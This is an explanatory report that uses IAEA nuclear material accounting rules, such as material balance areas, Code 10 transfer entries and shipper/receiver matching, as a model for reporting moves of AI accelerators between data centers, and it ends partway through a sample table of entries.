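# Nuclear Material Transfers Between Domestic Facilities as a Model for Reporting Moves of AI Accelerators Between Data Centers

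## Why nuclear material is counted, and why some want accelerators counted

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses nuclear safeguards to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Much of the work is bookkeeping. Operators of reactors, fuel plants and storage sites keep accounts of the uranium, plutonium and thorium they hold. Their governments report to the IAEA from those accounts, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find on site. The reports cover trade between countries and moves within a country, such as a shipment from a fuel plant to a power station.

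In the past few years, researchers who study how governments could verify limits on AI have proposed something similar for AI accelerators, the specialised chips companies use to train and run AI models. Their proposals would have governments know where accelerators are, and accelerators can move without crossing a border.

### What a safeguards agreement asks of a state

The legal basis of the nuclear system is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Article III requires every member except the five nuclear-weapon states to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. *Nuclear Safeguards Reporting System Requirements Specification* (Cain, Kovacic and colleagues, 2018), written for programmers of reporting software, explains that the state accepts safeguards on all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities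 on its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control. "Special fissionable material" means plutonium-239 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and "source material" means natural or depleted uranium and thorium. The agreement is comprehensive because it covers all of this material, so a government cannot declare only some of its reactors.

The five nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, are not required to sign such an agreement. So the two governments that lead in AI have never had to put all their own nuclear material under the system that some researchers propose as a model for accelerators.

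Nuclear safeguards exist to detect diversion. According to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008), safeguards agreements serve to verify that material does not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or to "purposes unknown". Because the agreements include this last category, inspectors do not need to find where a bomb is being built. It is enough that material has left its declared use and the state cannot explain where it went. A gap in the accounts may also have an innocent cause, such as a weighing error or a clerical mistake, so inspectors must find out what caused it.

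Safeguards track nuclear material rather than weapon designers because a nuclear explosive needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. The IAEA handbook therefore treats accountancy as the fundamental safeguards measure, complemented by containment (seals, walls, locked casks) and surveillance (mostly cameras).

The operator of a facility records the nuclear material that enters, leaves and is held in each material balance area, the basic reporting unit of nuclear accounts. The operator sends these records to the State authority, the national body in charge of nuclear accounts, which compiles them and reports to the IAEA. One of the forms it uses is the inventory change report, which lists increases and decreases. The IAEA sends inspectors to verify the reports. The state remains responsible for the accounting system even where a private company does the counting.

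The safeguards agreement states the general obligation to report. Subsidiary arrangements, which each state negotiates with the IAEA, fix the content, form and timing of reports. An attachment for each facility describes the site and applies those rules to it. Most of the work of copying this system for data centers would probably go into writing these attachments.

A state also has its own reasons to account for nuclear material. The handbook mentions physical protection, export controls and the fight against illicit trafficking, which would matter to a government even without inspections. Similarly, a country could keep a register of accelerators, listing their locations, types and identifiers, to stop theft and smuggling without any treaty.

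### Items and bulk material

Nuclear facilities differ in what their operators have to count. At most power reactors, the material comes in fuel assemblies, which are bundles of sealed metal rods. Each assembly has its own identification number. It spends some years in the reactor and then moves to a storage pool, and normally nobody opens it. The operator counts the assemblies and reads their identification numbers. Safeguards specialists call such a place an item facility.

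A plant that enriches uranium, makes fuel or reprocesses spent fuel handles bulk material in the form of gas, powder, pellets or solution. The operator has to weigh the material and send samples to a laboratory. Every measurement carries some error, and a little material clings to pipes and filters. Even an honest operator's records therefore seldom match the measured amount exactly, and a large part of nuclear accountancy consists of statistical methods for judging whether a gap is bigger than measurement error can explain. The judgement is simpler at an item facility. If the records list 200 assemblies and the pool holds 199, either an assembly is missing or a record is wrong.

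Accelerators are like fuel assemblies in that they can be counted individually, carry serial numbers, and are not chemically processed into powder. An accelerator regime could therefore drop most of the statistics used in nuclear accounting. It would also lose a means of detection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which likens chip registries to nuclear material accountancy, points out that border detectors can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but that accelerators are not radioactive.

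### Accelerators, servers and the H100-equivalent

An accelerator is a chip that performs many simple arithmetic operations in parallel, which is what training and running an AI model mostly consists of. Nvidia's H100 is the usual point of reference. Operators buy accelerators in servers, which are metal chassis that hold several accelerators (often eight) together with ordinary processors, memory and network connections. A data center is one or more buildings that supply rows of these servers with electricity, cooling and network links. A technician can move an accelerator from one server to another, so a server is a less permanent bundle than a fuel assembly.

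Suppose that on 17 June an operator ships 144 servers of eight accelerators each, or 1,152 accelerators, from site A to site B in the same country. On 22 June, site B counts 143 servers on arrival. Either eight accelerators are missing or somebody has miscounted.

A count of chips does not show how much computing capacity a shipment contains, because a new accelerator may do several times the work of an old one. Many authors therefore convert to H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100. The shipment of 144 servers amounts to 1,152 H100-equivalents if the servers hold H100s, and 3,456 if they hold chips three times as fast. A chip's lead over the H100 varies with the precision of the arithmetic (16-bit, 8-bit or lower), so two people can reach different figures for the same shipment unless the precision is specified.

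### Why verification proposals count accelerators

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international agreements on AI in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and the eighth would track chip production instead. The people behind these proposals broadly agree, but the comparison covers only proposals with detailed enforcement or verification measures and is not evidence of what governments would accept.

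The case for counting accelerators is that it would help inspectors verify limits on AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Inspectors cannot see a training run from outside a building, but the hardware is easier to track. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because accelerators are expensive and specialised, and frontier AI development needs thousands of them.

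Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the 1,152 accelerators in the shipment are worth about $36 million and the missing server about $250,000. No company would lose track of hardware worth $36 million, and few would ignore the loss of a $250,000 server.

Frontier training runs use thousands of accelerators, but the draft's ban starts at a smaller scale. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 sixteen-bit operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, 1,152 of them would reach 10^24 operations in about twenty days, so one ordinary truck convoy could carry enough hardware for a banned run. The draft also prohibits keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored facilities, and the missing server holds half that number.

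Few firms make these chips, which makes them easier to count from the start. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that the most advanced factories depend on. A register could therefore begin at a handful of factories, an advantage that uranium accounting lacks.

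Once AI chips leave the factory, their owners are far better known than their locations, and this gap is the strongest argument for recording locations. Koopmanschap and Barten draw on data from Epoch AI, a research institute, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them, about 78%, to the company that owns them, but the facilities it had identified housed only 15%. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers would locate more of them.

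Satellites close part of the gap, because a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that stands out on a building of its size. A facility with 1,000 H100-equivalents, a little less than the June shipment, can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred fit in a twelve-metre container. The 10-megawatt detection limit rests on a single open study, as Koopmanschap and Barten concede, and intelligence agencies may see more. But if all 1,152 accelerators went to an undeclared warehouse instead of site B, satellite images would not reliably reveal it.

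A government that lists every accelerator once must also record such moves, or its register will become less accurate with each shipment. Chips can also go missing in transit, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect theft or diversion along the way to become easier as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Even an accurate register shows only where an accelerator is, not what it computes. The proposals rely on inspectors, cameras and devices on or near the chip to check that.

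Their analysis leaves out two matters that affect domestic moves. They assess technical feasibility and set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections. They also do not work out how the United States and China would check that the other side enforces the rules properly at home. The IAEA does this checking in the nuclear system, but no equivalent body exists for accelerators.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

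No international agreement in force in December 2026 appears to require states to report their accelerators. The schemes that would are all researchers' proposals, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs does not yet exist. A first obligation would most likely come from talks between the United States and China, but nothing the two governments have made public includes one.

However, China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September 2026 that China and the US had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Within two days, both governments had confirmed a standing dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts. Both provide for an exchange of views on risks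 and benefits, a next exchange in or by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The channel is for emergencies and carries no inventories. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

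Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention chips. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

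On 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The guardrails could include reporting of accelerators, but nothing public suggests that they will. The US also tightened its own rules that week, with an interim Commerce Department rule on exports of processors to several countries and on remote access by Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. This unilateral rule covers foreign customers and does not require states to report to each other what they hold.

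Nuclear accounts are used to check a promise that states have already made. Accelerator accounts would have to be designed before anyone knows what promise they would be used to check, or whether a government will want them for its own purposes first. It is therefore an open question whether the operator should have to report moving the 144 servers from site A to site B, even though they never leave the country. If it should, the unit also has to be chosen: one consignment, 144 servers, 1,152 accelerators by serial number, or a total in H100-equivalents.

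## Which moves cross a reporting boundary

A state reports a move of nuclear material only when the material goes from one material balance area to another. By the same rule, moving the 144 servers between site A and site B would be reported only if the sites count as two areas rather than parts of one.

### Two conditions and one rule

A material balance area can be a whole power station, one section of a factory or a group of scattered laboratories. Under the IAEA handbook, an area qualifies only if the operator can determine how much nuclear material each transfer brings in or takes out. The operator must also be able to determine the physical inventory, meaning the stock actually present, whenever necessary and by a specified procedure.

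Anyone who knows the stock on 1 January and every later arrival and departure can calculate how much should be there on 30 June and compare that figure with a count. This check fails if material can leave by an unmeasured route, which can make the calculated figure wrong, or if nobody can count the stock, which leaves nothing to compare the figure with.

The state must report an inventory change to the IAEA when material crosses this same boundary, but not when material moves within it. An operator can shift a spent fuel assembly from one rack of a storage pool to another without any report. If the assembly goes to a store that is a separate area, the state must report the move, even if the two buildings are adjacent and belong to the same company.

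Operators still record internal moves. The European Union runs its own safeguards system under the Euratom treaty, and the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation on guidelines for the application of Regulation (Euratom) No 302/2005* (2005) lists internal transfers among the operating records that a plant should keep for at least five years. A data center operator could likewise log moves between rooms and show inspectors the log on request, without reporting each move.

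### Changes inside an area that still need a report

The IAEA handbook lists three changes that alter the accounts even though no material leaves the area. Nuclear transformation in a reactor uses up uranium and creates plutonium while the fuel stays in place. Enriching or blending uranium can shift a quantity from one category to another, such as from natural to enriched. An operator may also split or combine batches, which are the portions of material that the accounts treat as single units. In addition to these three, material that an operator sets aside as waste and stores in the area comes off the area's inventory but remains under safeguards.

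Two of these changes have close counterparts for accelerators, although accelerators do not turn into other accelerators. Shredding a burned-out chip reduces the stock without a shipment. Moving accelerators from one server to another changes the batch structure, which matters if the register lists servers as units.

Connecting servers that used to work separately into one large cluster is a looser counterpart to enrichment, because the same chips can then carry out a training run that they couldn't before. If a treaty limits training runs, this rewiring may matter more to inspectors than moving chips between sites, and a system that reports only moves would miss it.

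### How the areas set the amount of reporting

Most nuclear facilities are a single area. Large processing plants often have several. For a fuel factory, the IAEA suggests three: a store for incoming material, the process and a store for finished fuel.

Splitting a plant into more areas adds entries to its accounts, because each internal boundary adds a shipment and a receipt. Suppose a factory receives one consignment of uranium powder, turns all of it into fuel and ships the fuel in one go. If the factory is one area, its accounts show one receipt and one shipment. If the first store, the process and the second store are separate areas, each records a receipt and a shipment, for a total of six entries.

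The IAEA gives two reasons for accepting the extra work. First, differences between the amount a supplier stated and the amount the factory measured stay in the incoming store's accounts, separate from process losses. Second, measurement errors are easier to detect in the process accounts when those accounts exclude the large stocks at either end. Neither reason matters much for accelerators, because staff can count them exactly, but with smaller areas inspectors would still know which building to search when a server is missing.

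Operators usually propose the areas to the State authority, and the IAEA must agree to those used for its safeguards. In the EU, the Commission sets them after close consultation with the operator and the member state, according to the draft regulation attached to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (Euratom) 2025/492* (2025). A state may subdivide the IAEA's areas for its own purposes, as long as the agreed measurement points stay the same. The national authority then receives reports of moves that are not reported to the IAEA. An AI regulator could likewise record every move between the rooms of a data center, while a treaty body received reports only of moves between sites.

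Dividing a site into smaller areas need not greatly increase the number of reports. The European Commission describes an operator who sends a few grams of material each day from one area to a laboratory in another area of the same installation. If the rules for that installation allow it, the operator may report one monthly shipment of 30 items instead of 30 shipments of one item. A data center could group its daily moves of faulty accelerators in the same way.

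### Small holders in one area

Areas can also be very large. Many places, such as university laboratories, hold only a little nuclear material. The IAEA treats a place as a "location outside facilities" if it customarily uses one effective kilogram or less. This unit weights uranium by its enrichment. One kilogram of plutonium is one effective kilogram, and so are 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5% or ten tonnes of natural uranium. A state can combine several of these locations into one area. A sample that moves between two laboratories in the same area crosses no boundary, so the IAEA receives no report of the move, even if the laboratories are hundreds of kilometres apart.

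The EU limits this relief. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), a member state's authority can ask to group small holders and then supervises the group's reporting. The group may hold no more than one effective kilogram in total, and the inventory listing must show what each member has. Even if every member sent its entire stock to one laboratory, that laboratory would hold no more than a single small location is allowed to hold. The regulation also provides for a "catch-all" area for very small holders, and its reporting form has fields to identify the holder that ships or receives, so transfers can still be traced after holders are merged.

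Without such a limit, merging areas would be risky for accelerators. A hundred companies that each own ten eight-accelerator servers have 8,000 accelerators in total, nearly seven times the June shipment. If they formed one area, all 8,000 could end up in one warehouse without a report. But a limit as low as the one for unmonitored sites in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100-equivalents, would let the whole group own only two H100 servers and would spare almost nobody from reporting. A usable limit would have to be higher than that but below the size of cluster that the treaty is meant to prevent. It would also need a periodic list of each holder's stock to show when chips have started to collect in one place.

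### What "domestic" means in the European Union

A company that ships fuel from Germany to Spain enters the code SD on the inventory change form in the European Commission regulation, and the Spanish receiver enters the matching code RD. Two sites in the same German town would use the same pair of codes, because SD covers a transfer to any material balance area within the European Union. The codes for exports and imports, SF and RF, apply only to transfers to or from countries outside the EU. The regulation has been in force since July 2025, but the annex with these codes applies only from 16 October 2028. The annex of the 2005 regulation stays in force until then.

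France is a partial exception, as the only EU member with nuclear weapons. A shipment from Belgium to France also takes the code for transfers within the Union, but the operator must notify the Commission in advance if the consignment exceeds one effective kilogram, or if its shipments to France may exceed that total within twelve months. The same articles require no such notice for a shipment from Belgium to Germany. The likely reason is that France has its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA while the other 26 members share one, so material that enters France passes from one agreement to another.

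In this system, a transfer is therefore domestic if the same authority keeps the accounts for both facilities, even if it crosses a national border. If the EU kept one register of AI accelerators for all its members, a move from Ireland to Sweden could count as domestic, and a clause exempting domestic moves would then exempt moves between any two member states. A treaty would have to name the territory it means and say whether a move between two members of a bloc counts as leaving that territory.

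### Four boundaries for accelerators

A regulator could draw the reporting boundary around at least four kinds of area. The smallest is the data hall, a room with rows of servers and their cooling. Next is the campus, one or more buildings on a single plot that usually share a power supply. The third is one operator's whole fleet in the country, treated as a single area, and the fourth is the country itself. A move abroad would cross all four boundaries, but which domestic moves must be reported would depend on the boundary chosen.

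| Boundary | Operator ships 144 servers from A to B | Operator moves a server to the next hall | Operator sells a server but leaves it in its rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Reported | Reported | Not reported |
| Campus | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator's fleet | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| Country | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

Data halls easily meet both nuclear conditions, since they have few doors and staff can count what is inside. But routine moves between rooms would generate many reports. Suppose a campus with 50,000 accelerators sends one in a hundred to a separate repair room each month and replaces them from the same room. That makes 500 moves out and 500 moves in, none of which changes the campus's computing capacity. Grouped monthly entries would keep the paperwork small, but reporting these moves would still add little,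 because an inspector already at the campus can walk to the next hall.

If the campus is the boundary, the June shipment has to be reported but the repairs do not. This option is closest to nuclear practice, where a facility is normally a single area. It also suits the hardware, which enters and leaves through loading docks where staff can scan serial numbers.

Shared buildings are the main complication. Many data center owners rent space to several companies, each with its own servers, and none of them can vouch for the others' stock. The IAEA handbook allows a state's areas to cover one operator or several. Under a similar rule, a shared campus could have one area per tenant, or a single area for which the landlord reports.

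A fleet-wide boundary would please large operators, who could move hardware freely between their sites. But the June shipment would go unreported. Between 17 and 22 June the servers would be inside the boundary but not at any site, and if one were lost, the accounts would not show it until the next count of the entire fleet. That count would be reliable only if it covered every site and all hardware in transit at the same time.

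A fleet-wide area would also make it easier to hide missing servers. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists borrowing material from other facilities in the country during an inspection as one way a state might conceal a diversion. An operator with a fleet-wide area could similarly drive servers from B to A before inspectors counted A, and drive them back afterwards, without breaking any reporting rule. A duty to report moves between campuses would make such a move a violation if it went unreported. A dishonest operator could still fail to report it, but camera footage of a single truck or a serial number in the wrong building would then be evidence of a violation.

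If the country is the boundary, only imports, exports, domestic production and scrapping change the account. That could be enough for a treaty that capped each country's total stock, but it would not help with limits on what any one site may hold or compute. Most countries would also struggle to meet the second nuclear condition, because the locations of most frontier AI chips are not public, and a government that does not know where its chips are cannot count them to check the total.

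The campus is the best of the four boundaries for limits that apply to sites or training runs. It is the largest area that still separates A from B, so it produces the fewest reports of the boundaries that reveal the June shipment.

### Buildings joined by fast network links

Networks complicate this choice because operators can use fast optical links to spread one training run across accelerators in separate buildings. Suppose A and B are ten kilometres apart and linked in this way. Moving 144 servers from one to the other does not change their combined computing capacity, so a regulator concerned with capacity might treat them as one area and not require a report.

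European nuclear practice offers an analogy in its definition of a site, which is distinct from a material balance area. The site boundary determines which buildings inspectors may enter, sometimes at two hours' notice. In its 2005 guidelines, the European Commission advises drawing this boundary around buildings that serve the same nuclear purpose. Common ownership does not determine the boundary, and a fence does not necessarily mark it. Two separate areas of land can form one site if their buildings are functionally connected, and the Commission recommends a supporting document that explains the connection.

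Sites and material balance areas serve different purposes, and the same division would work for data centers. Inspectors counting servers need to know which building to go to, so A and B should remain separate areas for counting, and the operator should report the June shipment. Checking a limit on training requires knowing what the two buildings can do together, so the operator could declare the link and the regulator could add up both stocks.

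The declaration would need updating more often than a nuclear site description, because a nuclear site changes when somebody builds or demolishes something. A data center operator can open or speed up a link between two existing buildings in far less time, without moving any servers. A regulator would also have to set a link speed above which two buildings count as joined, and keep lowering it as engineers improve methods for training over slower links.

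### Boundaries of place and boundaries of control

Except for the fleet, all the boundaries so far are based on location. A government can also base a boundary on who controls the accelerators and what they are used for, as US export law does. Section 734.16 of the Export Administration Regulations defines a "transfer (in-country)" as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, regardless of how far the item moves.

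Suppose sites A and B are in the same foreign country and the servers hold chips that the US controls. Driving 144 servers from A to B and using them for the same purpose is not a transfer under this definition. The operator does make a transfer by selling the servers to another company, even if they never leave their racks, or by keeping them but putting them to a different use, such as military work. The definition does not cover moves inside the United States.

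A boundary based on control catches a sale even if the hardware stays in place, but misses a move between two sites run by the same company. A boundary based on location does the opposite. Export controls exist to keep technology from certain users, so they need the first kind, while inspectors who have to find the hardware need the second. Rented computing fits neither well. A cloud customer can run a training job while the hardware stays in place and in the operator's possession, so a rule based on control would have to state whether the customer counts as the user.

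Nuclear accounts mainly track where material is, but they also record some legal changes. The EU buys part of its uranium under agreements that attach conditions to it, which the European Commission regulation calls "particular safeguard obligations". With permission, an operator can exchange the obligations on two comparable quantities of uranium. This exchange has its own code in the inventory change report, even though no uranium moves. A register of accelerators could similarly record a change of owner as its own type of entry, separate from moves between campuses.

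A January 2025 rule from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, came close to doing this. It set conditions for data center operators that wanted approved status. Operators approved to build in many countries had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between those countries under that approval. They also had to give notice of planned data centers in any country they had not named before.

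The country was the natural boundary because the rule set limits by country. An approved operator based in the US or one of a group of close allies could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside that group, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A move between two sites in the same country could not change any of these shares.

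The rule also set a boundary based on control, barring transfers to companies based in China and to people working for parties on US sanctions lists, wherever they were. It separately required a complete account of chips by facility every 1 February and 1 August, including those that operators had lost, relocated or resold. In a country covered by that accounting, the June shipment would have needed no advance notice, but the August figures should have shown 1,152 fewer accelerators at site A and 1,144 more at site B.

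Operators never had to comply with most of the rule's requirements. On 13 May 2025, two days before those requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

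## How a shipment and its receipt are recorded and matched

When nuclear material moves from one material balance area to another, one report records a decrease in the shipping area and another records an increase in the receiving area. The State authority and the IAEA then check that the two reports agree. If the campus is the reporting boundary for accelerators, the June shipment would produce the same pair of reports, one from site A and one from site B.

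### The entry for a domestic transfer

Inventory change reports follow a format called Code 10, after the numbered parts, or codes, of a state's subsidiary arrangements. Each state agrees its own text with the IAEA, based on a model. The format has two versions, the fixed format and the newer labelled format. The IAEA's *Contents, Format and Structure of Reports to the Agency* (2017) is the model for the labelled format. The fixed format dates back to the 80-column cards of the early 1970s, and Cain and colleagues consider it practical for states with small or moderate nuclear programmes. The labelled format followed in the late 1970s, when larger states had quantities with too many digits to fit the columns.

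In the labelled format, a three-digit number precedes each piece of data. The number 411 marks the type of change, so a domestic receipt contains the string "411:RD#". Each area numbers its reports in one unbroken sequence and numbers the entries within each report, so an inspector who asks about entry 16 of report 24 from a given area is referring to exactly one line.

Each entry covers one batch, which can be a single fuel assembly or a set of drums. One set of codes must describe everything in the batch, so if some of the drums hold a different compound, the operator has to report two batches.

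Cain and colleagues give a sample entry from an imaginary country called Neptune. In it, area NND1 reports receiving one spent fuel assembly from the reactor area NN-B on 15 December 2014. The change code is RD, for "receipt domestic". NN-B's own report of the same move would carry the code SD, for "shipment domestic".

Two more fields name the shipper and the receiver. Operators must fill them in for a transfer, because otherwise nobody could match the shipment to its receipt, but may leave them blank for changes inside one area. A domestic receiver has to name the area, while an importer who does not know the exact foreign area may give only the country.

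The date is the day on which the change occurred or the operator established it. A measurement point code, taken from a list in the facility attachment, shows where the material entered or left the area. The four-part description code that follows gives the material's physical form, chemical form, container and irradiation status. In the sample, B/Q/1/G means a complete fuel element, made of dioxide, in no container, and irradiated. The shipper and the receiver must use the same description code, so one cannot record a batch as powder and the other as pellets.

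The batch name in the sample is 045C8 and the number of items is one. For loose powder or liquid, where a count would be meaningless, the operator enters zero. The last entries list 163,257 grams of enriched uranium, of which 1,306 grams are uranium-235, and 1,498 grams of plutonium. Operators report enriched uranium and plutonium in grams, and natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium in kilograms.

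The IAEA's *Report Forms and Explanations for Their Use* sets out the fixed format, in which the shipper and receiver should use the same batch name, of at most eight characters. The labelled format lets the receiver choose a new name, but the receiver must then repeat the shipper's name in a separate field or write "UNKNOWN" there.

A one-letter field that will matter a good deal for accelerators records where the reported weights of nuclear material come from. M means that the reporting area has just measured the batch itself, and N means that it is passing on another area's measurement. T and L mark figures that the area has reported before, T for its own measurement and L for another area's. A fuel plant enters M when it ships a new assembly, and the reactor enters N on receipt. The reactor enters M later, once it has calculated how much uranium the fuel has lost and how much plutonium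 it has gained.

### Why the receiver starts with the shipper's figures

A facility that receives uranium first records the quantity the shipper stated, even if it plans to measure the material itself. If its measurement differs, it reports the shipper/receiver difference as a separate entry with the code DI.

Suppose a storage site ships 20 drums of natural uranium powder to a fuel plant in the same country on 3 March. The storage site records the shipment as 4,000 kilograms of uranium. The drums arrive on 5 March at the fuel plant, which already has 10,000 kilograms on its books. Staff weigh the drums and send samples to a laboratory, because a scale also weighs the oxygen and moisture in the powder. The result, which comes back on 20 March, is 3,996 kilograms of uranium.

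| Date | Reporting area | Code | Quantity | Fuel plant's books afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Storage site | SD | 4,000 kg | 10,000 kg |
| 5 March | Fuel plant | RD | 4,000 kg | 14,000 kg |
| 20 March | Fuel plant | DI | 4 kg | 13,996 kg |

The difference is the shipper's figure minus the receiver's, here 4,000 − 3,996 = 4 kilograms. A positive difference lowers the receiver's book inventory. If the laboratory had found 4,003 kilograms, the difference would be −3 and the book inventory would rise to 14,003 kilograms.

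The fuel plant books the shipper's figure on arrival because it is responsible for the drums from 5 March but learns their exact content only on 20 March. If it waited for the laboratory result, 4,000 kilograms of uranium would be in neither facility's accounts for two weeks.

The rule also requires the shipment and receipt entries to match. Any real disagreement about the quantity belongs in the DI entry, so a difference between the shipment and receipt means somebody has made a clerical error. Such errors are easy to make. Cain and colleagues print their sample receipt both as a table and as the string of data a computer would send. The table gives 163,257 grams of uranium, but the string gives 163,275. A program that compared this string with a correct shipment entry would flag the 18-gram difference.

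Under the IAEA handbook, the receiver dates the adjustment to the day it determined the difference, 20 March in the example. On 10 March the plant's books showed 14,000 kilograms, the best figure available at the time. If the plant backdated the adjustment to 5 March, an inspector who had copied the books on 10 March could no longer reproduce that figure.

After the DI entry, the national total is four kilograms lower, because neither the storage site nor the fuel plant has that material on its books. It may never have existed, since both sites measure with some error, or somebody may have removed it in transit. It takes a series of such differences to tell which. Suppose random measurement errors on a batch this size typically produce a difference of about 4 kilograms in either direction. Over ten batches, these errors would partly cancel out, and the total would typically be about 4 × √10,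 or 13 kilograms. If all ten batches arrive 4 kilograms short, the total is 40 kilograms, about three times as much, and probably either one of the scales is off or somebody is taking powder. The fuel plant has to calculate this total anyway, because it must report it in one line at the end of each accounting period.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civil nuclear sites. Under its *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports* (2018), the shipper and the receiver each file a Form 741 with a national database. The receiver should confirm that the quantity is consistent with the shipper's report. Licensees must resolve every statistically significant difference and correct its root cause, rather than only making an adjusting entry. They usually compare items, seals and gross weights, and they measure the material where appropriate. A difference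 within the expected error can be left as it is.

### Pairing each shipment with its receipt

The SD entry and the RD entry come from different areas, often in different reports, so they have to be paired. Safeguards specialists call this transit matching. A program looks for a shipment and a receipt that name the same two areas, the same batch and the same description, and then compares the quantities. Cain and colleagues recommend that every state build this function into its software, since the state needs to know whether material in transit has arrived.

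A match can involve more than one shipment or receipt. If 12 of the 20 drums arrive on 5 March and the other eight arrive on a second truck the next day, the fuel plant may report two receipts, of 2,400 and 1,600 kilograms, against one shipment of 4,000. The storage site may also report two shipments that the plant records as one receipt. Cain and colleagues allow for matches between several shipments and several receipts, where only the totals can agree. Software that accepted only one-to-one pairs would report false alarms in all these cases.

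A shipment stays open in the records until a matching receipt is reported. Cain and colleagues suggest that the software should flag any domestic transfer whose matching report has not arrived within a set time, after which the State authority investigates. The same applies to a receipt without a shipment, which may mean that the shipper forgot to report or that the material came from somewhere else. The time limit has to cover both the journey and the reporting deadlines, because a receipt that has not yet been reported looks the same in the records as a shipment that never arrived.

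The IAEA also matches the reports and sends its results to the state. Cain and colleagues advise states to produce their own list of open and closed transfers and compare it with the IAEA's. If a transfer is closed on the state's list but open on the IAEA's, a report was probably lost on its way to the IAEA or arrived with a wrong code.

Domestic transfers are easier to match than exports. An exporting state never receives the other country's accounting report and depends on its trading partner to confirm that the material arrived. For a domestic transfer, the same authority receives both the shipper's and the receiver's reports. A government could therefore set up a system to match shipments and receipts of accelerators within its borders without another government's help.

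### Correcting what has already been reported

When matching reveals a clerical error, the operator must correct the accounts without erasing anything. In Code 10, every entry carries a status letter. N marks a new entry, C a correction, A an addition to an earlier report and D a deletion. Entries marked C, A or D must also give the report and entry number they refer to. A fifth letter, U, marks an entry to ignore, which a state uses, for example, to report that an area holds no material.

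A correction repeats the whole entry, including the fields that have not changed. If the operator later finds another mistake, the new correction refers to the previous one, not to the original entry. Only the latest entry counts in the accounts, but the IAEA keeps the earlier ones and marks them as inactive. Corrections have no time limit, but the state must report a change as soon as it knows that one is needed.

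Operators also add and delete lines by making later entries. An operator who left a receipt out of a report with 23 entries adds it later as entry 24 of that report. In another Neptune sample, an operator exported one batch of fuel but listed it on two consecutive lines, and a later entry deactivates the second line. If the deletion was a mistake, the operator can restore the line by correcting the deletion.

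The reference number has to be right because the computer uses it to find the entry to replace. Cain and colleagues give a sample report that corrects the weight of a natural uranium shipment to 105 kilograms. They describe it in the caption as correcting entry 18 of an earlier report, but the sample's reference field points to entry 32, so a computer would replace the wrong shipment.

A correction fixes a mistake in a report. If the storage site had typed 4,000 kilograms when its own records showed 3,400, it would file a correction, and the fuel plant, having copied the figure, would have to correct its receipt too. Both corrections would keep the original dates in March. A DI entry also changes the books, but it records a shipper/receiver difference, where the two sides' measurements disagree and neither side has made a mistake.

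An accelerator register would also need to preserve the original entry when an operator corrects it. If entries could be overwritten, then after an inquiry began, an operator could lower the number of servers it reported shipping to match the number received. With a chain of corrections, the regulator would see that the operator had originally reported 144 servers and changed the figure after the inquiry began.

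### The June shipment as two entries

Under a register modelled on Code 10, sites A and B would each file one entry for the June shipment. The servers in the table are assumed to hold H100s, and the area codes and batch name are invented.

| Field | Site A's entry | Site B's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting area | SITA | SITB |
| Entry status | N (new) | N (new) |
| Type of change | SD | RD |
| Shipper | SITA | SITA |
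| Receiver | SITB | SITB |
| Date of change | 17 June | 22 June |
| Measurement point | Outgoing dock | Incoming dock |
| Batch name | JUN17A | JUN17A |
| Shipper's batch name | Not used | JUN17A |
| Description | H100, in eight-accelerator servers, working | H100, in eight-accelerator servers, working |
| Number of items | 144 servers | 143 servers |
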